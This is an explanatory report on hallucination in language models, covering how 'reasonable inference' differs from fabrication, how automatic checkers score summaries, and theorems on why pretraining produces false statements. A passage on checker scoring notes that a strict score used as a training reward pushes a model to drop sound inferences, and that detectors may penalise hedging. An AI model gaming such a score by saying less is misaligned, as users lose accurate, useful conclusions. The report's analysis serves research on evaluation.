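# Reducing Hallucination in Language Models Without Blocking Valid Inference

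## Hallucination, evidence and inference: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or plausible but unsupported by the model's evidence. Most remedies restrict the model to statements it can back up. This reduces hallucination but also hinders ordinary reasoning, because a reasoner with incomplete evidence often has to conclude more than the evidence guarantees.

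The difficulty arises in ordinary material. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) includes a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4 of a written conversation between Greg and Betsy. Greg has to stay after hours and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny. Betsy can't, because she has to work long hours too, and she reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary describes Johnny as "their son", though neither Greg nor Betsy calls him that in the conversation.

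Most readers would come to the same conclusion. Greg calls Betsy "honey", the two have divided up the kindergarten days, and both treat getting the boy home as their responsibility. But Johnny could be a grandson, or Betsy's child by an earlier partner. Ferracane and colleagues call this kind of inference circumstantial, because the conversation contains only circumstantial evidence for it. They classified it as an error but allowed that it may be reasonable in everyday conversation.

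They also explain why the direct evidence is missing. Cooperative speakers give each other as much information as they need and no more, according to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity. Greg and Betsy know whose child Johnny is, so neither has a reason to mention it. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't know, and would probably like to. Such inferences are riskier in some settings, though. For example, a model that infers diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar may record a diagnosis that no doctor made.

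### A scale of support

Statements about Greg and Betsy's conversation fall into five grades, according to how much support the conversation gives them.

| Grade | Relation to the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The source contains it, in these words or equivalent ones | Greg has to stay after hours. |
| Entailed | It must be true if the source is true | Greg and Betsy both have to work today. |
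| Made probable | The source gives good reason to believe it, without a guarantee | Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son. |
| Merely compatible | The source leaves it open and gives little reason to believe it | Johnny has a sister. |
| Contradicted | It cannot be true if the source is true | Betsy is free to collect Johnny today. |

Even strong evidence for a conclusion may not entail it. Betsy's remark about Tuesdays makes it almost certain that the conversation takes place on a Tuesday, but does not entail it, because she could be complaining about an arrangement that broke down last week.

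Researchers have long tested computers on a coarser version of the scale. In natural language inference, described in *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The neutral label covers everything from the nearly certain to the far-fetched. For *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked people to set a slider to the probability of each hypothesis. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, people put the chance that he is performing a song at 95%, and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. Both hypotheses were labelled "neutral". The entailment label was also loose. It was applied to the inference from a boy hitting a ball with a bat to his playing in a baseball game, which the annotators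 thought 78% likely.

This matters in practice because some programs that check summaries for hallucination rely on natural language inference. With three labels, such a checker puts "Johnny is their son" in the same class as "Johnny has a sister". A numerical score does not necessarily help, because the probability that a source entails a statement is a different quantity from the probability that the statement is true, given the source. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a coin flip. Given only that someone flips a coin, a system that estimates the probability of entailment should assign zero to "the coin comes up heads", although the chance of heads is one half.

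Zhang and colleagues also note that an influential series of tests used "entailment" to mean anything a typical reader would infer is most likely true. By that standard, the conversation entails that Johnny is the couple's son. This report uses the word in its strict sense.

### How a model produces text, and what it has to go on

A language model writes one word, or one fragment of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in its artificial neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance.

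In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels for true and false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Developers then train it further, for instance on example answers and on ratings of its own attempts, to make it follow instructions and give useful replies. Many recent systems also generate intermediate steps before the final answer, and the model produces those steps in the same way as any other text.

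A model's evidence can come from its parameters or its prompt. The parameters retain a good deal of information from the training text, and researchers call this retained information parametric knowledge. The prompt is everything the model receives at the time of use, including the question, the earlier conversation and any documents. Grounding means tying a model's statements to identifiable evidence, usually documents in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

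The Johnny inference needs both the messages in the prompt and the background knowledge that two people who share the kindergarten run and call each other "honey" are usually the child's parents. The messages don't contain that knowledge, so a model can only have it from training. An instruction to use only the supplied text would therefore rule out this inference as well as invention, if a model followed it literally.

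Information in the prompt can also conflict with what a model has stored in its parameters. For example, a user might write that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital of France. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reviews earlier experiments which found that models often stay with what they have memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when the facts change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for RAG, since changing facts are a main reason for fetching documents.

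### Faithfulness and factuality

An output can conflict with either of two sources of evidence, or with the world, which may differ from both. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source a user supplies and "factuality" for agreement with the world.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows the difference between faithfulness to a document and factual accuracy. A document wrongly says that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the document. A model that answers "Cape Town" is faithful to the document, even though the Games were not held there. Grounding can make an answer match the document, but the document itself may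 still be wrong.

Unfaithful statements can be further divided into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may happen to be correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the summaries its annotators read were wrong. Those summaries came from systems much weaker than today's.

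Maynez and colleagues do not count something as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, so the classification depends on what "infer" means. If it means entailment, "their son" is an extrinsic hallucination, but if it also includes probable conclusions, GPT-4 made no mistake.

Definitions also differ in other ways. Bang and colleagues call an output an extrinsic hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination,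 while a researcher on general question answering might not. They propose that every evaluation specify what counts as true, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Without these details, a claimed 40% cut in hallucinations is hard to interpret. In this report, "hallucination" covers both false and unsupported statements, which need separate names wherever a result holds for only one of them.

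A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI treats abstention as a third kind of response, alongside right and wrong answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that an error counts as a hallucination only if it is confident, because an admission of doubt would warn the reader. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed that the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

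Kim and colleagues group abstentions and low-confidence answers together as expressed uncertainty, which makes sense for their purpose. But a low-confidence answer such as "Johnny is probably their son" gives the reader the inference that the conversation supports, while an abstention such as "I don't know whose child Johnny is" does not. Liu and colleagues similarly insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims and that an evaluation should not merge them.

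### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Philosophers call an inference ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond what the premises logically contain. Deduction is not ampliative. If all As are Bs and this is an A, it must be a B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes two main kinds of ampliative inference. Induction relies on frequencies alone. If 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then she very likely speaks both. Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. For example, you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, you hear that they have been jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up. Inferring "their son" is also abduction, since parenthood best explains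 how Greg and Betsy talk about Johnny.

Scientists use the same form of reasoning. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unknown planet was responsible, although the observations did not entail one, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the irregularity. An inference to the best explanation is limited by the explanations people have thought of, and no one had yet thought of the right one for Mercury.

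Ampliative conclusions are defeasible, which means that new evidence can overturn them even if every original premise is still true. Suppose we learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. They did have a row and they did go jogging, but we can no longer infer that they reconciled. This cannot happen in deduction, because adding premises cannot cancel an entailment.

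In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock uses perception as an example. A wall looks grey, which justifies the belief that it is grey without proving it. Pollock distinguished two ways new evidence can defeat a conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. If Betsy wrote that Johnny's parents were back on Friday, that would rebut the conclusion that he is her and Greg's son. An undercutting defeater only breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. If Greg and Betsy ran a childminding service, "your days" would fit any child in their care, though Johnny might still be their son.

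A reasoner therefore has to be willing both to draw conclusions and to give them up. *DERELAB* (2026) tests language models on both by releasing facts one at a time over a conversation. Some new facts defeat an earlier conclusion and others are irrelevant, and a good reasoner changes its mind only in response to the first kind. A model that never went beyond entailment would have nothing to retract, but it would contribute little. Zhang and colleagues observe that a new sentence in a discourse is almost never entailed by another, because it would then add no information.

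Logicians call an inference valid only if the premises entail the conclusion. This report uses "valid inference" more broadly, for any conclusion that the evidence makes probable enough to assert with the confidence expressed. For example, evidence that is too weak to justify saying "Johnny is their son" may still justify saying "Johnny is probably their son".

### The problem

A rule that permits only entailed statements prevents fabrication, but it also excludes most useful conclusions. Permitting probable statements keeps those conclusions but sometimes lets an error through. Suppose nothing is known about 100 of the Flemish students except that 96% of such students speak both languages. A model that asserts that each student speaks both will be right about 96 times and wrong about four. If the model is restricted to entailed statements, it can't assert this of any student, so it avoids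 about four false statements but omits about 96 true ones.

More generally, suppose a model asserts a conclusion whenever its probability given the evidence is at least some threshold *t*. If the probabilities are accurate, the expected number of errors among *N* assertions is at most *N*(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.95, a thousand assertions will contain at most 50 errors on average. Raising *t* lowers this bound, which reaches zero at *t* = 1, but also makes the model withhold more true conclusions.

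The arithmetic assumes that the model knows the probabilities. There is a statistic for Louise, but for Johnny the model has to estimate how strongly a few messages support a family tie. The threshold therefore works only as well as those estimates match the facts (calibration) and separate right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). The right threshold also depends on the harm an error would do, which is low for a family relationship in a chat summary and high for a diagnosis. The task is to reduce errors to a rate that users can accept while losing as few sound conclusions as possible.

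## Whether an unstated inference counts as a hallucination

Counting a model's hallucinations requires a rule for conclusions that the source supports but does not state. Researchers have adopted several such rules, and the same sentence can be a hallucination under one but not under another. Suppose a report states that a city paid for a new public transport policy out of its climate fund and will publish yearly figures on exhaust emissions, but does not state the policy's purpose. A model summarises the report and writes, "The policy aimed to address sustainability challenges."

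### One sentence under rival definitions

The example is adapted from George and Stuhlmüller's *Factored Verification* (2023), which doesn't include the details about the fund and the figures. They count the sentence as a hallucination unless the source explicitly gives sustainability as the goal, even if another document confirms it. Both work at Elicit, whose software searches and summarises academic papers, and in the summaries they studied each claim cites a paper. The strict rule makes sense in that setting because a reader who follows a citation expects to find the claim in the paper. If it isn't there, the citation is wrong, however good the other evidence for the claim may be.

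Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, would also call the sentence a hallucination, but they would then check whether it is true. If the city's published strategy names sustainability as the aim, the sentence is a factual hallucination, which they consider less harmful and sometimes useful. In one of their examples, a BBC article mentions "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps a reader who doesn't know the name.

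Such additions are often right. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, an older summarisation model. The article supported 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were factual hallucinations, meaning true additions, 14.8% were non-factual hallucinations, and 1.9% misused information from the article. Just over half of the additions were true. Maynez and colleagues had found more than 90% of additions wrong, but they judged whole phrases, which can be wrong in more ways than a name can, and their summaries came from earlier systems.

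Cao and colleagues labelled an addition non-factual if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. That default is sensible for news about public officials but works badly for private matters. Nobody can look up online whose child Johnny is or what a particular patient suffers from, so every inference about such matters, however strong, would be labelled non-factual.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document does not entail alone but does entail when combined with outside knowledge. In its example, an article says that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A summary that says he won the Masters Tournament is correct, but only a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket can tell. The transport sentence is Out-Dependent if outside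 knowledge settles what the city wanted. If outside knowledge only makes the aim likely, the sentence counts as "Fabricated", along with pure inventions.

*LongNovel* (2026), a set of test cases for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels, has the most lenient rule. *LongNovel* instructed its annotators to accept any "reasonable inference". For example, in one novel, snow holds an army in the north, and a character remarks that the soldiers will be at their keenest in spring. A summary may therefore say that the army is expected to march south in spring. The transport sentence would probably pass under this rule.

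The same instructions prohibit invented emotions, which are harder to distinguish from valid inferences. After a man's downfall, the character Bixie sneers that it is deserved retribution for framing his father. Under the annotators' guidelines, a summary that says Bixie feels satisfied contains a hallucination because the text doesn't support the feeling, though many readers would say that the sneer supports it.

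Kim and colleagues propose defining hallucination as confident incorrectness, so a sentence counts only if it is false and the model states it confidently. If the city really wanted sustainability, there is no hallucination. If it wanted something else, the flat statement is a hallucination, but "the policy probably aimed at sustainability" is not. Oddly, this definition accepts a lucky guess but counts a well-founded conclusion as a hallucination if it happens to be false and the model didn't hedge it. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

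| Rule | What decides the verdict | Verdict on the transport sentence |
|---|---|---|
| George and Stuhlmüller | Whether the source backs it explicitly | Hallucination |
| Cao and colleagues | Whether the source entails it, then whether the world confirms it | Factual hallucination if the city's strategy confirms the aim, otherwise non-factual |
| Ding and colleagues | Whether the source entails it, alone or with outside knowledge | Out-Dependent if outside knowledge settles the aim, otherwise fabricated |
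| *LongNovel* | Whether a reader could reasonably infer it | Probably no hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether it is false and stated without doubt | Hallucination only if the city had some other aim |

Liu and colleagues argue that such definitions share one structure and differ in what counts as the truth. This difference explains much of the table. For a citation tool, the truth is what the paper contains, and for someone advising the city, it is what the city wanted. The quality of an inference depends instead on how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Of these five rules, only the one in *LongNovel* accounts for the strength of that support, and it sets no minimum.

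### Inferences in dialogue summaries

The choice of rule has a large effect on error counts, as the dialogue study by Ferracane and colleagues shows. They had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarise conversations from SAMSum, a collection of short written chats made up by linguists, and DialogSum, a collection of natural spoken dialogues. The prompts included no sample summaries. Two linguists hired through the freelance site Upwork marked every passage that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it. A linguist on the research team then sorted the errors by type.

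About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency, whereas earlier research on news articles found a rate below 5% for GPT-3. Circumstantial inferences, such as "their son", made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, compared with 1% of BART's. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca and more than half of those by the older models. The newer models' errors thus more often came from inferring things the source did not state. The disappearance of other mistakes does not fully explain this difference, since Alpaca's summaries contained errors more often than BART's did.

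An evaluator who accepted circumstantial inferences would therefore remove more than a third of the two models' recorded errors. The share of faulty summaries would fall by less, because some summaries with these inferences also contain other errors.

The annotators did not always agree on what to mark, and their pairwise F1 was 66.94. This measure treats one person's marks as the answer key and scores the other's against it, so identical marks score 100. The instructions may be partly responsible for the disagreement. Annotators had to leave common knowledge and "a logical inference" unmarked, but mark new information that relied on "external facts or deductions", and the instructions did not explain how to tell an inference from a deduction.

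The 38% also includes guesses as well as conclusions that almost any reader would draw. In another conversation, Peyton asks for a video game and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter", which Ferracane and colleagues find plausible. But "honey" suggested a couple when Greg said it to Betsy, and Peyton could equally be Cameron's partner.

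Ferracane and colleagues consider a wrong guess more serious in a clinic than in a chat between friends. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for clinical inferences but a weaker reason to ban them, because a clinical note that leaves out an obvious diagnosis can also mislead the next doctor.

### How an automatic checker reaches its score

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on programs. A typical checker works in three steps:

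1. It splits the output into separate claims. "The policy, which began in 2021, aimed to address sustainability challenges" becomes one claim about the date and one about the aim.
2. It tests each claim against the source. Some checkers use an entailment model, a program trained for natural language inference. As Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, describe, the source serves as the premise and the output as the hypothesis, and the model returns a probability of entailment. Other checkers ask a large language model to act as judge.
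3. It combines the results, usually by computing the share of claims that the source supports.

George and Stuhlmüller's checker uses a language model for both the splitting and the testing. For each claim it asks GPT-4 whether the source supports it and reads off the probability that GPT-4 assigns to the answer "Yes". It then multiplies the probabilities together:

*P*(summary) = *P*(claim 1) × *P*(claim 2) × … × *P*(claim *n*)

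The product of the claims' probabilities estimates the chance that the whole summary is correct, on the simplifying assumption that the claims are right or wrong independently. It falls quickly as the number of claims grows, so ten claims with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.60.

Suppose the summary of the transport report contains ten claims. The report states eight of them. The other two are inferences, each with a probability of 0.9. One is that the policy aimed at sustainability, and the other is that the mayor supports it, since she opened the first new bus route. A strict rule gives a claim one point if the source states or entails it and zero otherwise. A graded rule gives each claim a score equal to its probability. A second summary replaces the inferences with two invented claims, each with a probability of 0.01, and a third contains only the eight stated claims.

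| Summary | Strict share | Graded share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stated claims and two well-founded inferences | 8/10 = 80% | 9.8/10 = 98% | 0.81 |
| Eight stated claims and two inventions | 8/10 = 80% | 8.02/10 = 80.2% | 0.0001 |
| Eight stated claims only | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% | 1 |

The strict rule gives the careful summary and the one with inventions the same score. It also rewards deletion, since a model that drops both inferences raises its score from 80% to 100%. Developers who use the score as a training reward give the model an incentive to drop inferences. The graded rule separates the first two summaries clearly, but deletion still raises the score by two points. Any score based only on the claims a summary contains will reward saying less, unless the evaluator also measures what the summary leaves out.

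A checker that uses the three labels of natural language inference applies the strict rule, because a claim is not entailed if any exception is possible, however unlikely. For example, the city may have wanted to relieve congestion and used the climate fund because no other budget had money left. That possibility is enough to make the sustainability claim "neutral", even though it has a probability of 90%, and inventions with a probability of 1% get the same label.

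Checkers of this kind did poorly on the dialogue summaries. Ferracane and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries. Guessing gives 50%. Two entailment-based checkers scored 49.7% and 46.9% on the language models' summaries. ChatGPT scored about 60% when asked directly whether a summary was consistent.

The best method reached 70%. It used a separate prompt for each type of error, including one for circumstantial inference, and then rated every suspicious passage from 1 to 5 for support. Any passage rated below 5 counted as an error, even if it had fairly good support.

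George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. In one case, the summary reported a finding that immigration had shortened hospital waiting times, and added that population policies can indirectly affect waiting times. GPT-4 flagged the added claim as unsupported, even though it wrote that the claim "may be a reasonable inference".

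In George and Stuhlmüller's method, a model then rewrites the summary to address the flags. The rewriting cut GPT-4's estimated hallucinations from 0.84 to 0.46 per summary. Some of that reduction may come from removing reasonable inferences, but the paper gives no separate count of these.

### Measuring degrees of support

Research on uncertain natural language inference replaces the three labels with a probability. Chen and colleagues collected these judgements by giving annotators sliders. Zhang and colleagues used a coarser five-step scale, from "very likely" to "impossible". With probabilities, a user can set a checker's threshold at, say, 0.8 for a chat summary and 0.99 for a prescription.

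A probability by itself does not show where the support comes from, however. Transport policies often aim at sustainability, so a model might write that sentence about any of them and usually be right, whatever the report contained. Cao and colleagues found a way to measure the source's own contribution, at least for names and numbers. Their detector computes two probabilities for each item *e*, given the rest of the summary *c* and the source *S*:

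- prior probability: *P*(*e* | *c*), without the source
- posterior probability: *P*(*e* | *c*, *S*), with the source

The method assumes that reading the source should hardly raise the probability of an item that is wrong. A simple classifier that used the item's probability with and without the source, together with whether the item appeared in the source, judged factuality correctly 91% of the time, compared with 81% for a check of word overlap alone. The test covered only items in BART's summaries of BBC articles, so it does not show that the method would work for a conclusion about someone's motives. But comparing the two probabilities is the right way to tell an inference from a stock phrase.

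Defeasible natural language inference adds a third sentence to the premise and hypothesis. The task is to predict whether this update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. "The council had declared a climate emergency a week earlier" strengthens the conclusion about sustainability, and "The climate fund was the only budget with money left" weakens it.

A checker needs this ability even for claims that someone states outright. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper by Abridge, a company that produces clinical notes from recorded consultations, gives the example of a patient who says he has been taking Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself and says it is Lexapro. A checker that looked only for the best-matching sentence would find support for Prozac and miss the correction.

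A graded checker must also demand less evidence for a hedged claim than for an unhedged one. Many existing detectors do not reward hedging. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. When the models were not invited to admit ignorance, the detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to responses that expressed doubt, compared with 0.54 and 0.43 for two kinds of confident error. The questions were trivia that two small models answered from memory, so the result may not carry over to inferences from documents. It does suggest that optimising a model against such a detector could discourage hedging.

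### Checkers that separate inference from fabrication

Since 2025, several groups have built checkers or test sets with more than two verdicts. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models, including GPT-5. Annotators could use the intermediate label "Out-Dependent" only if they cited a reliable web page. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations, and across the models an average of about 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent. How an evaluator counts Out-Dependent sentences can therefore matter as much as the fabrications. The detectors that Ding and colleagues tested had particular difficulty with these sentences.

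Ding and colleagues designed their scheme in response to FaithBench, an earlier test set that labels a hallucination "benign" if a reader would find it acceptable. They object that "acceptable" is too subjective to apply consistently. Their stricter definition is easier to apply, but it allows an unstated conclusion only if the source and outside knowledge together entail it, so a conclusion that is 90% likely still counts as a fabrication.

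Abridge draws the line elsewhere. Two of the three researchers behind the dialogue study gave Abridge as their affiliation, and its guidelines develop their idea of circumstantial evidence into five grades:

- directly supported
- circumstantially supported, reasonable inference
- circumstantially supported, questionable inference
- unmentioned
- contradicted

An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident making it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if another interpretation is also plausible. Abridge's example of a likely inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Those details are much stronger evidence of diabetes than general talk of blood sugar, but they are not conclusive because doctors also prescribe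 metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome.

A second scale rates the harm an unsupported claim could do, from minimal to major. Rating support and harm separately is better than using a single hallucination rate, because it lets a clinic tolerate a doubtful claim about a patient's hobby but reject an equally doubtful one about a dose.

In Abridge's internal tests, its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims and GPT-4o caught 82%. Since a program that flagged every claim would catch 100%, these figures don't show how many reasonable inferences the detector would also flag. That would require a false alarm rate, which the white paper doesn't give.

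Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito, another clinical documentation company, measured how much the judging rule changes the hallucination rate for the same notes (*Beyond Literal Summarization*, 2026). A language model wrote notes for 100 consultations. A strict judge, told to flag anything not directly stated, found an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. A second judge, which accepted medically reasonable inferences, found 9.1%, and human annotators found 10.4%.

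The gap between the judges reflects more than how they treat inference. The strict judge had also flagged "emesis" for vomiting and "lisinopril" for Zestril, its brand name. The second judge had a database of medical terms and drug names to check such cases against, and it could search the whole consultation for evidence. The paper does not separate the effects of these changes. The second judge and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may not have flagged the same claims.

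The published sample also shows that a lenient judge can miss unsupported details. The note describes a 54-year-old with a 15 pack-year smoking history. The transcript gives no age, and the patient says only that he smoked for about fifteen years, which equals 15 pack-years only if he smoked a pack a day. Neither detail appears in the paper's claim-by-claim breakdown. The judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript records no vital signs.

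It also accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist, because medical guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. Guidelines are good evidence that a referral would be appropriate, but the plan in a clinical note records what the doctor decided. The inference therefore justifies suggesting a referral to the doctor, but not recording it as the doctor's plan.

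*LongNovel* offers some evidence that people can apply a rule about reasonable inference consistently. Two annotators checked 204 summaries and reached an agreement of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But their task was easier than that of the linguists who marked the dialogues, because they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one and many of the faults had been inserted deliberately.

The task was harder for models. The best single model reached a balanced accuracy of 83% on the longest texts, which were about 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. The paper attributes some failures to models' inability to connect a series of specific actions with a correct general description of them. A checker with that weakness will flag sound generalisations even when its instructions permit them.

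## Why pretraining produces false statements, and for which facts

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The example comes from a 2025 OpenAI preprint. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that pretraining creates a tendency towards such guesses even if every sentence in the training text is true.

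Some of the training text gives people's birthdays, so a model that learns to imitate it will write sentences that state birthdays. If someone's birthday never appeared in training, the model can still write such a sentence about them, but it hasn't learned the date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Word probabilities are useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones.

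### Generating text and recognising valid text

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a simpler task they call "is-it-valid", in which a classifier labels a text as valid or as an error. Half of the test set is valid texts from the same source as the training data, and the other half is picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a cut-off, the text gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error". The cut-off is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper holds for any model and any error-free training source:

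err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test set that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of plausible texts that are valid and that are errors.
- *δ* is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off and how often the training source produces those same texts.

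The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. Above the cut-off, the classifier is wrong when it labels an error valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test set, because the errors share half of the set equally. The model generates the same error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the error's share of the test set.

Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. Valid texts make up half of the test set, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of the training source that lies below the cut-off. The model generates text from this region at the same rate, to within *δ*. Little of that output can be valid, since there are only |*V*| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two regions gives the theorem.

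Suppose one person's birthday never appeared in training and "I don't know" is not an option. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Its only mistake is on the true date, but that date fills half of the test set, so err_iiv is one half. No date lies above the cut-off, so *δ* is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

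The first correction term, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A true-or-false question has one right and one wrong answer, so the term equals 1 and the theorem gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The second term, *δ*, is a weak measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, *δ* compares how often a model generates the texts above the cut-off with how often they occur. It does not measure the confidence a model states in an answer. Pretraining should keep *δ* small. If a model gave these texts too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, and training would probably find such a simple improvement. The measure is weak because even a model that gives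 every text the same probability has a small *δ*.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that never makes errors. OpenAI describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its output is so unlike ordinary text that *δ* is large.

### Facts that appear only once

Given Theorem 1, the next question is which valid texts are hard to recognise. Correct spelling is easy to recognise because regularities separate "Greetings" from "Greatings", but birthdays are hard because a name gives no clue to the date. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by assuming that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the others. Their model also counts "I don't know" as a valid answer.

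How often a model must get such facts wrong depends on how many of them are missing from its training data. The singleton rate, which estimates this, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a small training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's four times, and those of two private citizens once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

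Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It approximates the "missing mass", the probability that the next example will be something new. Removing one of the ten mentions shows why it works. If we remove one of Einstein's, the other nine still include his birthday. If we remove a private citizen's, the other nine don't include that birthday, so it would have been new. This happens for two of the ten mentions. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, so it is 20% even though half of the four people in the example appear only once.

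Theorem 3 of the *Nature* paper applies this to language models. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. In Kalai and colleagues' summary example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

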